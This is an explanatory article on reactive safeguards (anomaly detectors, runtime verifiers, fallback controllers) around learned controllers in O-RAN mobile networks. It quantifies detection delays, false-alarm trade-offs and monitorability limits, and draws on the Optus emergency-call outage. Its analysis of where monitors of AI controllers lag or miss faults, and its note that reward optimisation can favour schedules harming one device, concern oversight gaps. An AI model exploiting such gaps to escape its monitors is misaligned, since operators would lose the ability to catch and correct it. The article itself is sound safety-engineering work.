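# Reactive Safety Mechanisms in AI-Driven Networks and Why They Cannot Guarantee That Unsafe Actions Are Avoided

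## Learned network controllers and safeguards that act afterwards

A reactive safety mechanism, or reactive safeguard, is a component that monitors what a controller has done to a system and intervenes when the result looks wrong. Network operators and researchers put these safeguards around software that runs parts of a mobile network. Some of this software now learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. The safeguard may be an alarm for unusual traffic, a checker that compares events with written rules, a simple backup program that takes over, or a routine that restores the previous settings. In their reactive form, all of them act only after a command has taken effect, which raises the question of whether they can ever guarantee that a network avoids unsafe actions.

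### One cell, one decision every 10 milliseconds

For example, a single cell might have one base station and thirty devices that want to send data to it. The devices share a few radio channels, and two devices that transmit on the same channel at the same time can drown each other out. So every 10 milliseconds, a controller picks which devices may transmit during the next 10. Its inputs are measurements, such as the strength of each device's signal and the amount of data waiting in each queue. A hand-written controller might simply let the devices take turns. A learned controller is a program that has learned its own rule for choosing devices from these measurements, often by trial and error.

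The standard form of that trial and error is reinforcement learning. The program observes the state of the network, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which in this cell could be the count of packets that got through. Training adjusts the program's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so as to raise the expected total

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula mentions a limit that the network must respect, as Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, point out. If a schedule that ruins one device's connection lifts the total for the other twenty-nine, training pushes the policy towards that schedule. Engineers can add limits as constraints, but Lu and colleagues note that a prominent family of methods for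 doing so satisfies them only on average and only once training has converged. Policies along the way can break them. Hence the interest in something outside the learned program that keeps watch over it.

### Where such controllers run

In traditional base stations, this kind of software stayed inside the equipment supplier's product. O-RAN (open radio access network) is an architecture that lets separate applications, possibly from other companies, read a base station's measurements and control it through standard interfaces. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces O-RAN to 2018, when five mobile operators founded the O-RAN Alliance. The applications run on a platform called the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which has a slow and a fast version. Applications on the slow version are called rApps, and those on the fast version are called xApps. An xApp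 receives measurements from the radio equipment and sends commands back over an interface called E2.

| Where the decision runs | Kind of software | Time for one loop | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC, in the operator's management system | rApp | more than 1 s | load-balancing policy, long-term planning, model training |
| Near-real-time RIC, near the edge of the network | xApp | about 10 ms to 1 s | handovers, traffic steering, shares of capacity |
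| Inside the radio equipment | dApp (proposed) | less than 10 ms | scheduling, beam management |
| Inside the radio equipment | the base station's own scheduler | every slot, a millisecond or less | which device uses which piece of spectrum |

dApps are still mostly at the research stage. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) listed custom control loops below 10 milliseconds as unsupported. Researchers proposed decision-making inside the radio equipment that same year, according to I and colleagues. *dApps* (2025) later described an architecture for building these applications and integrating them with the base station's software, on the grounds that control loops based on rApps and xApps are unsuitable for real-time control. Lu and colleagues still describe dApps as an extension outside the current specifications.

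The controller in the example cell sits at the very fast end of the xApp range. As an xApp, it would select which devices are eligible, and the base station's scheduler would assign the individual slots. It would have less than 10 milliseconds to compute a decision. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *SoK* that collecting the measurements, communicating, waiting for the decision, applying it and observing the result must all fit within the same budget. Claims to meet such budgets deserve some suspicion. Li and colleagues reviewed 139 families of papers on programs that interpret requests and make decisions for networks. In 50 of them, the program was claimed to fit a control loop or time budget, but only 4 supported that claim with a measurement that matched it.

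A KPI, or key performance indicator, is a reported measure of network performance, such as throughput, delay or the share of handovers that succeed. Operators derive KPIs from the base station's raw counts, which are called key performance measurements. A network slice is a portion of the network that an operator sets aside for one kind of service, with its own targets. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication, or URLLC, is a class of service with very tight limits on delay and loss, for uses such as coordinating vehicles or drones.

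Dividing capacity among slices has become a common task for learned xApps. In *AI-Native Open RAN*, Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues (2026) describe two experimental systems that do this. REAL runs a learning xApp on an open-source RIC, and DORA keeps learning online while it allocates resources among several slices. I and colleagues likewise say that today's rApps and xApps run in operators' laboratories and research testbeds, so most evidence about learned controllers in O-RAN comes from those settings and from simulation.

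### From proposal to recovery

Between a bad decision and a healthy network lie six events. In the example cell they go like this.

1. Propose: the controller outputs a list of devices.
2. Execute: the list takes effect and the devices transmit.
3. Measure: the base station counts failed transmissions and queue lengths, and sends a report.
4. Detect: a monitor, the component that reads measurements or events and decides whether to raise an alarm, finds something wrong in the report.
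5. Intervene: another command takes effect, for instance one that removes the learned controller from charge.
6. Recover: the queues drain and service returns to normal.

Anomaly detection happens at the fourth step. It compares measurements with a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Runtime verification happens at the same step but compares events with an explicit rule, such as "no device waits longer than 50 milliseconds". Neither changes the network by itself. A fallback controller acts at the fifth step. It is a simpler program, perhaps the one that lets devices take turns, and it replaces the learned controller after an alarm. Rollback also starts at the fifth step. It restores an earlier configuration or an earlier version of the learned program, in the hope that the sixth step follows.

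Each step takes time, and the controller keeps acting in the meantime. If the base station reports every 100 milliseconds, ten schedules execute between reports, so the monitor cannot notice a fault that began with the first schedule until all ten have run. Barker and colleagues write that the observation interval determines how fast a control loop can react, and that communication and computing delays mean a controller's action takes effect in a later state than the one it observed. The same limits apply to a safeguard that reads the same reports.

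Execution here means the moment a command takes effect on the network. In the cell, this is when the devices start to transmit, slightly after the controller produces its list. Execution is easy to confuse with three other events, which Li and colleagues distinguish from one another: the acknowledgement of a command, a later change in the measurements, and a check that the service works. An acknowledgement shows that a command arrived, but not that it was harmless.

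An unsafe action is one that breaks a stated limit as soon as it executes. Ibrahim and Nordin (2026), in *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, give a definition that fits the example cell. For each device in a schedule they compute the ratio of its signal to everything that disturbs it:

signal ratio of device *i* = *h*ᵢ / (sum of *h*ⱼ over the other scheduled devices + noise),

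where *h* is the strength with which a device's signal arrives. The schedule is unsafe if the ratio of any scheduled device falls below a threshold. Suppose two devices both arrive with strength 1, the noise is 0.1 and the threshold is 2. Alone, either device has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 and gets through easily. Together, each has 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.9, and both transmissions fail. The limit is broken from the first moment, and no later schedule can unbreak it.

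An unsafe state is a condition of the network that breaks a stated limit, and it may take several actions to reach. For example, data from an alarm sensor in the cell may have to arrive within 50 milliseconds. If the controller leaves the sensor out of one schedule, its data waits 10 milliseconds longer but can still arrive in time. If the controller keeps leaving it out, the oldest packet eventually passes the limit. No single schedule looks dangerous, but the growing delay is visible in the queue, so a fast enough monitor could step in before the limit is broken.

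A reactive safeguard can sometimes prevent an unsafe state by reacting to the early actions that lead to it, but it cannot prevent an unsafe action, because it responds only after the action has happened. Whether an omission is an unsafe action depends on the device's time limit. Missing a single 10-millisecond turn was harmless for the alarm sensor, but it can be a violation, and therefore an unsafe action, for a URLLC device that must send its data within 5 milliseconds.

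### The same component, before or after

None of the safeguards except rollback is reactive by nature. Take a short program that reads a schedule and computes the signal ratios above. If it receives a copy of the schedule after the devices have transmitted, it can only report the damage. If the schedule has to pass through it first, and it can withhold or replace the list, the identical program is a pre-execution check. What changed is its power to hold the command back. (Rollback is different because there must be a change in force before anyone can undo it.)

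O-RAN's interface allows safeguards to act either after an action has begun or before it goes ahead. According to *RIC-O* (2023), radio equipment offers xApps a Report service, which supplies information, and a Control service, through which an xApp can start a new procedure or resume one that the equipment has suspended. When an xApp receives a report of a handover, the handover is already under way. If the equipment has suspended the handover and is waiting for a response, the xApp can still keep it from going ahead, but waiting for the response delays the handover.

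Real workflows combine limits set beforehand with checks made afterwards. I and colleagues describe an example in which an operator wants to save energy by switching off part of an antenna array. An rApp works out how far the array can shrink without hurting service, and the slow RIC passes those limits to the fast one. Within the limits, an xApp picks a configuration from current measurements, and the radio equipment applies it. The operator then uses later measurements of energy and service quality to judge whether the model needs updating. The limits constrain the xApp's choice before anything executes, while the later measurements can reveal a bad choice only after users have experienced it. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish a scoring program that evaluates a finished network configuration from a deployment guard that checks an action before the controller admits it.

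The terms "runtime monitor" and "fallback controller" can each refer to a component that blocks commands before they run or one that corrects their effects afterwards. Claims about reactive safeguards apply only to the second kind, so a component's name is little help in determining whether they apply to it.

### The claim and its sources

In the same February 2026 paper, Ibrahim and Nordin of Sunway University in Malaysia describe the existing protection of AI-driven wireless networks as mostly reactive: anomaly detection on traffic patterns, runtime verification that flags broken rules, and fallback controllers that override the learned program after an unsafe action has executed. They write that these methods reduce the severity of failures but leave systems open to "transient but harmful events" and "cannot provide formal guarantees that unsafe actions will be avoided", which is the claim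 examined here. They do not list rollback, but it is also reactive.

That is three assertions, and they need different kinds of support. Whether reactive methods reduce severity has to be measured. Transient harm is possible because the safeguard responds only after the controller has acted, at least where an action does its damage on execution. The lack of a guarantee is a logical point about what a mechanism can ensure, and it does not mean that unsafe actions will happen. A well-trained controller with a reactive safeguard might run for years without an unsafe action, but that would be because of the controller.

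Ibrahim and Nordin also claim in their abstract that reactive mechanisms cannot guarantee reliability in URLLC settings. This differs from the claim that they cannot guarantee unsafe actions are avoided, because a reliability target normally tolerates a small rate of late or lost packets. A network could therefore meet the target despite an occasional unsafe action. The claim about avoidance is the one worth testing because it allows no exceptions.

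Ibrahim and Nordin cite two works for their description of current practice, and neither is a study of network safeguards. The first, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), is a general review of ways to make learning programs avoid damage, with examples that include helicopters, robots and a tax-collection system in New York State. It sorts methods into those that change what the program optimises and those that change how it explores. Some methods in the second group act before an action is executed. For instance, in a method by Geramifard and colleagues, a function checks the learner's proposed action, and a teacher's action replaces it if it looks unsafe.

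The second work, *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018), tests two algorithms on simulated aircraft, one on a simplified quadrotor and the other on altitude control. The quadrotor algorithm relies on "backups". *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) explains these as ways to bring the system back close to a state it has already visited. At every time step the controller searches for a backup, and it refrains from any action for which it finds none. This is a check before execution, which is nearly the opposite of what the citation is meant to illustrate. Ibrahim and Nordin use the term "reactive" loosely even in their own experiment, where the baseline they call a reactive guard also executes only schedules that have passed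 a safety check.

García and Fernández do make one argument relevant to the claim. A program that explores at random, without outside knowledge, has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, and by then the damage may be permanent. They are writing about learning, but a monitor that judges an action only by its consequences is in much the same position. The claim could therefore still be true despite its weak citations, but the assertion about severity lacks evidence from networks, and the assertion about guarantees needs its own argument.

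## Anomaly detection on network measurements

Ibrahim and Nordin's list of reactive safeguards starts with anomaly detection. It doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what a fault looks like, which helps with a learned controller because nobody can list every mistake it might make. But the detector needs measurements to tell a fault from ordinary fluctuation, and these take time to arrive. Under ideal conditions, mathematicians can calculate this delay quite precisely.

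### From a report to an alarm

Suppose the base station in the example cell sends a report every 100 milliseconds, and one KPI in it is the number of failed transmissions. Some transmissions always fail because radio conditions change from moment to moment, and the equipment sends the data again. A healthy cell might average 100 failures per report with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two reports in three fall between 90 and 110. The mean and standard deviation are a very simple model of normal behaviour.

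The detector gives each report a score, such as the number of standard deviations between its failure count and the average. A report with 125 failures then scores (125 − 100)/10 = 2.5. If engineers have set the alarm threshold at 3, this report raises no alarm, but one with 131 failures does because it scores 3.1.

Modelling normal behaviour is the hard part of anomaly detection in a real network. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Wan et al., 2026), a paper from the equipment maker Nokia, describes network traffic as bursty and non-stationary, meaning that its statistics change over time. Traffic in one cell sector combines the separate habits of hundreds or thousands of users. A single incident can also disturb dozens of related measures at once. According to the paper, forecasting models trained mainly on weather, financial or sensor data do poorly on telecommunications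 data, partly because they discard the relations between measures that would help with diagnosis. A learned controller adds another difficulty, because a new version of its policy can suddenly change what is normal.

### Three ways to score

The detector above compares each report separately with a fixed threshold. It is easy to understand and quickly catches a large jump, such as a rise to 160 failures, but it can miss a smaller rise that persists. Twenty reports in a row with 115 failures would be very strange in a healthy cell, yet none of them reaches the threshold.

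A reconstruction-error model looks at several KPIs together. The usual version is an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Engineers train it on normal reports, so it becomes good at rebuilding those and tends to be bad at rebuilding anything else. The score is the size of the mistake,

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *g*(*x*)‖²,

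where *x* is the list of KPIs in a report and *g*(*x*) is the rebuilt list. For example, suppose the demand for data in the cell and the data actually delivered normally rise and fall together, so that a report might read (30, 30) at night and (80, 80) in the evening. A model with a single number in the middle can rebuild both. If a report reads (80, 30), the closest it can get is (55, 55), with an error of 25² + 25² = 1,250. Neither 80 nor 30 is odd by itself, so a separate threshold on each KPI would miss the problem. The autoencoder still needs a threshold on its score, however, and in its basic form it also judges one report at a time.

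CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds the memory. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. It requires two models: *f*₀, the probability distribution of a measurement in normal operation, and *f*₁, its distribution after the fault. The detector starts at *S*₀ = 0 and updates a running sum with each report *x*ₜ:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*f*₁(*x*ₜ)/*f*₀(*x*ₜ))).

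It raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*. The logarithm is positive when the report fits the fault better than normal operation, and negative when it fits the fault worse. Without the maximum with 0, *S*ₜ could fall far below 0 during a long healthy period, which would delay the alarm for a later fault.

Suppose the fault raises the average from 100 failures to 110 and leaves the standard deviation at 10, and that both distributions are bell curves. The logarithm then simplifies to (*x*ₜ − 105)/10. If five successive reports contain 104, 97, 112, 118 and 109 failures, the sum after each report is 0, 0, 0.7, 2.0 and 2.4. On average, each report lowers the sum by 0.5 in a healthy cell, down to the floor of zero, and raises it by 0.5 after the fault.

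Engineers can combine these methods, for instance by feeding the autoencoder's errors into a CUSUM, which can raise an alarm after a long run of slightly bad reconstructions.

### Fewer false alarms mean later detection

A healthy cell will sometimes produce several bad reports in a row by chance, and at first a real fault looks just the same. Raising the threshold *h* makes it rarer for a chance run to reach it, but the sum then has further to climb after a real fault. No cleverer design gets round this entirely. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that as false alarms become very rare, the smallest achievable delay approaches

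delay ≈ ln(mean number of samples between false alarms) / *D*,

and that CUSUM achieves it. The delay here is an average over the randomness of the measurements, for the least favourable moment at which the change could begin. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *f*₁ from *f*₀: the average of ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)) when the fault is present, or how much evidence of the fault one sample carries on average. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation it equals (shift in the average)²/(2 × standard deviation²), which in the example is 10²/(2 × 10²) = 0.5.

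An operator who accepts one false alarm per million samples therefore waits about ln(1,000,000)/0.5 ≈ 28 samples for an alarm. With a report every 100 milliseconds, the delay is about 2.8 seconds, and a false alarm occurs about every 28 hours. At ten schedules per report, about 280 schedules execute before the alarm.

The size of the fault matters much more than the false-alarm setting. The table gives the average wait in the example cell, with the false-alarm rate fixed at one per million reports.

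| Rise in average failures per report | Divergence *D* | CUSUM, by Lorden's formula | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 11 s | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 s | 19 minutes |
| 20 | 2 | 0.7 s | 34 s |
| 30 | 4.5 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 60 | 18 | about one report, 0.1 s | about one report, 0.1 s |

A fixed threshold must be about 147.5 failures to produce so few false alarms. After a rise of 10, only about one report in 11,500 reaches that level, which explains the 19 minutes. The two methods work equally well for a very large fault, so the simpler one is sufficient in that case.

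Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 4.6 more reports (ln(10)/0.5), or less than half a second, which is small for a single cell. But an operator with 10,000 such cells would get about 360 false alarms an hour at the original setting. Cutting that to one an hour for the whole network increases the detection delay in each cell to 3.9 seconds.

These figures are optimistic because Lorden's relation assumes independent samples and a detector that knows both distributions, including the size of the fault. In a real network, one bad report makes another more likely even without a fault, and nobody knows *f*₁ for a mistake that a learned controller has never made. The formula can also be off by a few samples at ordinary false-alarm settings.

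More frequent reports speed up detection mainly when a fault is large enough to show in a single report. A report that covers 10 milliseconds instead of 100 contains about a tenth of the transmissions, and so about a tenth of the evidence. To detect a smaller fault, the detector therefore needs roughly ten times as many reports, and the wait stays about the same.

CUSUM is also designed for changes that last. Suppose the controller schedules two clashing devices once and never again. Both transmissions fail, which adds 2 to a count that normally varies by 10, and the clash is over 10 milliseconds later. No sensible threshold would detect a one-time change this small, so the detector never raises an alarm. If one of the devices was sending an urgent message, this is the kind of brief but harmful event that Ibrahim and Nordin have in mind.

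### What recent detectors report

To judge a detector as a safeguard, an operator needs to know at least its detection rate (the share of faults that lead to an alarm), its false-alarm rate and how long after a fault begins it raises an alarm. A detector can score well on the first two and still raise its alarms too late to be useful.

*XAInomaly*, a two-page abstract by Basaran and Dressler (2025), proposes a detector for ultra-reliable services in future 6G networks. It combines a deep autoencoder with a method for explaining the model's decisions, so that operators can see why it raised an alarm. Basaran and Dressler describe the framework as reactive and say it works in real time. They report a 25% advantage over competing explanation methods in the use of computing resources, and refer readers to a 2024 conference paper for the technical details. The abstract contains no detection rate,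 false-alarm rate or detection delay, so an operator could not tell from it how many unsafe schedules would run before an alarm.

Hussain, Bilal and colleagues (2026) give more attention to timing in *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 128 studies of network security. They write about attacks, but their argument about timing applies equally to a controller's mistakes. They report that sending traffic to a detector in a distant data centre takes 80 to 120 milliseconds, while services such as remote surgery or vehicle coordination allow only 1 to 10 milliseconds end to end. By the time the detector responds, "the unsafe action has already happened". They recommend running small models at the edge of the network, near the base stations, where the surveyed models take less than 10 milliseconds.

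That last figure covers only the time a model takes to process its input, not the wait for enough inputs to distinguish a fault from chance. A model that needs 5 milliseconds per report would still take about 2.8 seconds to detect the moderate fault in the example cell, because nearly all of the delay comes from collecting evidence. Total reaction time is longer still, since it includes carrying out the intervention. Hussain and colleagues do match data to purpose, using minute-by-minute call records to learn normal behaviour and catch slow attacks, and sub-millisecond radio measurements for urgent cases.

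Services with the strictest reliability targets lose so few packets that a detector has little evidence of a fault. Hussain and colleagues give a target of one packet error in a billion for URLLC in 6G. If a device sends 1,000 packets a second and its loss rate becomes ten times worse than this target, it loses one packet in 100 million, or about one every 28 hours. A detector that counts lost packets would wait more than a day, on average, for the first loss. It could respond sooner if it also monitored another measurement, such as signal strength, that deteriorated first.

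### When faults are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 out of a million hours of operation, added up over many cells, contain a fault. A detector that catches 99% of the faulty hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the healthy ones will produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

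where *p* is the share of hours with a fault, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *p* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add a single true alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to about 9%, and for half of them to be real it would have to be about 0.01%. By Lorden's relation, an operator pays for each of those reductions with a longer delay.

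Whether false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only makes the cell run an extra test that uses few resources, a hundred false alarms for each real one may be tolerable. If it takes control away from the learned controller, the cell repeatedly loses performance for no benefit. If it goes to a person, that person will learn that alarms are usually false. An alarm also doesn't identify which command caused the problem, so anyone who takes it seriously has to investigate.

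### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

An anomaly score measures how unusual the network's behaviour is, but the operator cares about whether the network has broken a limit. Unusual behaviour often coincides with a broken limit, since a healthy network stays within its limits most of the time, but a network can also behave unusually within its limits or break one while behaving as usual.

Unusual network measurements can be harmless. A football crowd can triple the traffic in a cell without breaking any limit, and a better version of the learned controller may serve everyone well with a pattern of schedules that no earlier controller used. An operator could retrain the detector on the new pattern, which is sensible as long as the pattern really is harmless.

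An anomaly detector can miss a fault that was present throughout its training data. Suppose the controller has scheduled one device at the edge of the cell too rarely ever since the operator installed it. If engineers train the detector on three months of measurements from this network, it learns the device's long waits as normal and does not flag them. Regular retraining can also hide a fault that grows slowly, if each new model learns the previous week's slightly worse performance as normal.

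Wu and colleagues suggest training future models on examples of known failures as well as normal operation. This makes the detector more like a classifier of unsafe states and should help it catch familiar faults, but it helps less with mistakes that nobody has recorded. No monitor can distinguish between two situations that produce identical measurements.

### Totals that hide grave failures

Operators often add measurements together because nobody can watch thousands of separate charts, but this slows the detection of a fault in a single cell. If one of 100 cells like the example develops the moderate fault, the total rises by 10 failures per report. The standard deviation of the total is 100, compared with 10 for one cell, because it grows with the square root of the number of cells when their fluctuations are independent. The divergence therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the delay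 for the same false-alarm setting grows from 2.8 seconds to over four and a half minutes.

Watching each cell separately requires 100 detectors, and each must raise false alarms 100 times less often to keep the total the same. That raises the delay to only 3.7 seconds. In this idealised setting, separate monitoring performs far better, and its main drawbacks are the computing it needs and the work of setting up the models.

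An outage in Australia shows how much a total can hide. On 18 September 2025, the mobile operator Optus lost part of its connection to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, for about 14 hours. The outage affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and a small part of New South Wales. AAP reported that 455 of the 605 emergency calls in that time failed. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* notes that the outage has been linked to several deaths. The regulator ACMA (2026) has since taken Optus Mobile to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions.

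Human mistakes during a planned firewall upgrade caused the emergency call failures at Optus, and no learned controller was involved. The case is still relevant because the monitoring would have had the same weaknesses if a learned controller had made the change. Kerry Schott led an independent review for the Optus board, and TelSoc republished a detailed account of it from the trade newsletter CommsDay. Shortly after midnight, engineers locked a gateway without diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon took another route, but most emergency calls did not. Optus monitored emergency calls as a nationwide total, which masked failures in individual states.

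The outage was hard to spot because it barely changed the total number of emergency calls. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls from all networks, found that the effect on its call volumes stayed within normal daily variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra told a parliamentary inquiry that it takes about 32,000 calls a day. At that average rate, about 18,700 would arrive in 14 hours, so the 455 missing calls amount to 2.4%. However, 75% of the emergency calls caught up in the outage failed.

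Some alarms did go off, so the total was not the only problem. Two days after the outage, Optus wrote in a draft statement, released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, that no alarms had alerted it to the failed emergency calls. The review later found that alerts had begun within minutes of the upgrade work. Nokia, the contractor, attributed the first alert to the upgrade itself. After a second alert, Optus asked whether it was connected with the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. Checks after the upgrade also showed call failures rising, but the engineers missed the increase.

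Schott called it astounding that staff could overlook alerts for this reason. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) objects to the tone of that judgment, because signals during operational work are often ambiguous and the review barely examines why dismissing these ones made sense at the time. The rarity of faults supports this objection. Fifteen earlier firewall upgrades in the programme had succeeded, and if harmless alerts are common during such work, an engineer who dismisses one will usually be right. But being usually right is not good enough for emergency calls, and a test call would have shown within minutes whether they were working. Optus ran its first tests only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. It restored service within an hour of that contact by having Nokia unlock the gateway.

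Within days, Optus began monitoring emergency calls state by state, and it now makes about 2,000 test calls a day across smaller regions, TelSoc reports. A test call checks directly whether the service works, so it needs no model of normal traffic and does not depend on someone in trouble dialling first. But it can detect a fault only after the fault occurs. If Optus spreads the calls evenly over Australia's roughly 340 regions of this size, each region gets about six a day. An outage across several states would then disrupt test calls within minutes, while one confined to a single region could go unnoticed for hours.

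## Runtime verification against written rules

A runtime verifier can catch a single clash between two devices that an anomaly detector misses, provided somebody has written a rule against it, such as a minimum signal ratio. It does not have to collect statistical evidence, so most of the detection delay disappears. The remaining delay is the time a measurement takes to arrive, plus any slack in the rule.

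Runtime verification suits learned controllers because it treats them as black boxes. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) contrasts it with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and therefore needs a precise model of it. *Argo* (2025) applies model checking to programs that run inside network equipment by translating them into a form that a standard model checker can search. A runtime monitor needs only the events of the current execution, and its verdicts cover only that execution.

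### From a rule to a verdict

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G*φ* means that *φ* holds at every step from now on, F*φ* that it holds now or at some later step, and X*φ* that it holds at the next step. Let each report from the base station be one step, and let *h* be true when a slice's delay is over its limit. The rule "if a slice's delay exceeds its limit, it must be back within three reports" then becomes

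G(*h* → (X¬*h* ∨ XX¬*h* ∨ XXX¬*h*)).

After any report over the limit, at least one of the next three must be within it, so only four reports in a row over the limit break the rule. The monitor is an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and can change state with each event. Here it only has to count how many reports in a row have been over the limit.

| Current state | If the next report is within the limit | If the next report is over the limit | Verdict in this state |
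|---|---|---|---|
| 0: last report within the limit (start) | 0 | 1 | not yet known |
| 1: one report over the limit | 0 | 2 | not yet known |
| 2: two in a row | 0 | 3 | not yet known |
| 3: three in a row | 0 | broken | not yet known |
| broken | broken | broken | violated |

Suppose the limit is 20 milliseconds and eight reports give delays of 14, 23, 26, 19, 22, 24, 27 and 25. The automaton goes through states 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and broken. If reports come every 100 milliseconds, it reaches the broken state 300 milliseconds after the first of the last four reports, and up to 400 milliseconds after the delay crossed the limit.

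The verdicts have exact definitions, which depend on what could still happen. Let *u* be the events so far. The verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of *u* obeys the rule;
- violated, if no continuation of *u* obeys it;
- not yet known, in all other cases.

The monitor can never declare the delay rule satisfied, because four bad reports could always follow. It can declare some other rules satisfied, such as one requiring that a new slice carry no traffic until its limits are loaded. Once the limits load before any traffic flows, the monitor can declare that rule satisfied and stop checking it.

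Bauer and colleagues' procedure generates the table automatically from the rule. It builds one automaton for the event sequences that obey the rule and another for those that break it. In each, it marks the states from which there is still a continuation the automaton accepts. The monitor runs both automata on the incoming events. When the first is no longer in any marked state, the rule is violated, and when the second is no longer in one, the rule is satisfied. The monitor gives its verdict at the earliest event that determines the outcome.

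### How much warning a rule gives

The delay rule gives a fallback controller time to act before a violation. A controller that takes over in state 2 has 200 milliseconds until the report that could complete the violation, and one that takes over in state 3 has 100 milliseconds.

The rule "never switch off the only cell serving an emergency call" leaves no such room. Its automaton has two states, "not yet known" and "violated", and it moves from the first to the second when the cell is switched off, which also cuts off the caller. The monitor reports the violation at the earliest event that settles the verdict, but by then the call has already been lost. A faster monitor could get the cell back on sooner, but it could not prevent the call from being dropped.

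Even when a rule has slack, the verdict can come later than the operator would like. Suppose the slice has a backlog that will take a second to clear. The delay will certainly stay over the limit for four reports, yet the verdict remains "not yet known" for the first three, because the definition counts every continuation, including ones that this network cannot produce. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to most traditional methods in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. These methods look only at the trace of events and not at what the environment can do next, so a correction that waits until the trace starts to break the rule may come too late for a learning system. An earlier verdict would require a model of the network, and one advantage of the method was that it did not need one.

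### Rules that no finite run can break

A runtime monitor can never determine whether a network meets the seemingly reasonable requirement that "every request is eventually served", written in linear temporal logic (LTL) as G(request → F served). A request that has waited for a week could still be served tomorrow, so the rule is not violated. If every request so far has been served, the next one might wait forever, so the rule is not satisfied either. The same argument applies after any finite number of events, so the monitor has a single state and its verdict is always "not yet known".

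*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) gives almost the same rule as an example, with acknowledgements in place of service. Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from specifications that engineers had written for real systems, and 43 of the monitors had only one state, which never gives a verdict. The other 54 had about as many states as their formulas had symbols, although in theory a monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula.

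Researchers call a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further events would produce a definite verdict. A monitor can still miss violations of such a rule. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a rule that every request must receive an acknowledgement and that no second request may come before it. This rule is monitorable because two requests in a row always break it. But if a client sends one request, gets no answer and never sends another, the client waits forever and the monitor reports nothing. Every violation shows up after finitely many events only for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

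The usual fix is to add a deadline. "Every request is served within 50 milliseconds" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation at the 51st millisecond. The monitor needs a clock to do this, because if it updates only when a request or response arrives, it cannot detect a deadline that passes in between. In the delay rule, the regular reports act as the clock.

Falcone and colleagues instead propose splitting "not yet known" into "currently true" and "currently false". An operator would then at least learn that a request is pending. But a busy network nearly always has some request pending, so "currently false" would be a poor reason to take control away from the AI.

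### Reporting and blocking

A verification monitor reads events and outputs verdicts, whereas an enforcement monitor outputs the events themselves after stopping, delaying or replacing those that would break the rule. Falcone and colleagues require that an enforcement monitor's output obey the rule and differ as little as possible from its input. The rules it can enforce depend on its powers, such as whether it can only halt the system or can also hold events back and release them later.

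Like the signal-ratio program, the two-state automaton for emergency calls could serve in either role. It can report "violated" after the switch-off, or hold the command until the call ends. Falcone and colleagues concede that the two roles are not always distinct in practice, because some verification monitors run error-handling code when they find a violation. These monitors intervene only after the violation, so they are still reactive safeguards.

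### Runtime verifiers in real networks

*Aragog* (Yaseen, Arzani et al., 2020) presents a verifier for firewalls, address translators and similar network software. Developers modify the software slightly to export events, and operators describe each violation as a pattern of events, such as two machines both acting as the primary for the same connection. Aragog turns each pattern into an automaton. Small programs running next to the network software discard events that cannot affect the verdict, and central verifiers process the rest.

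Aragog only reports violations. Yaseen and colleagues placed the verifiers off the traffic path to avoid slowing traffic down. In a test on a distributed firewall, the median time from violation to alert was about 70 milliseconds. In that time, the controller in the example cell would execute seven more schedules. That delay is very short for people who repair software. Aragog found four bugs in a gateway that handles traffic for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and operators had needed over an hour to identify the cause of some of the same violations.

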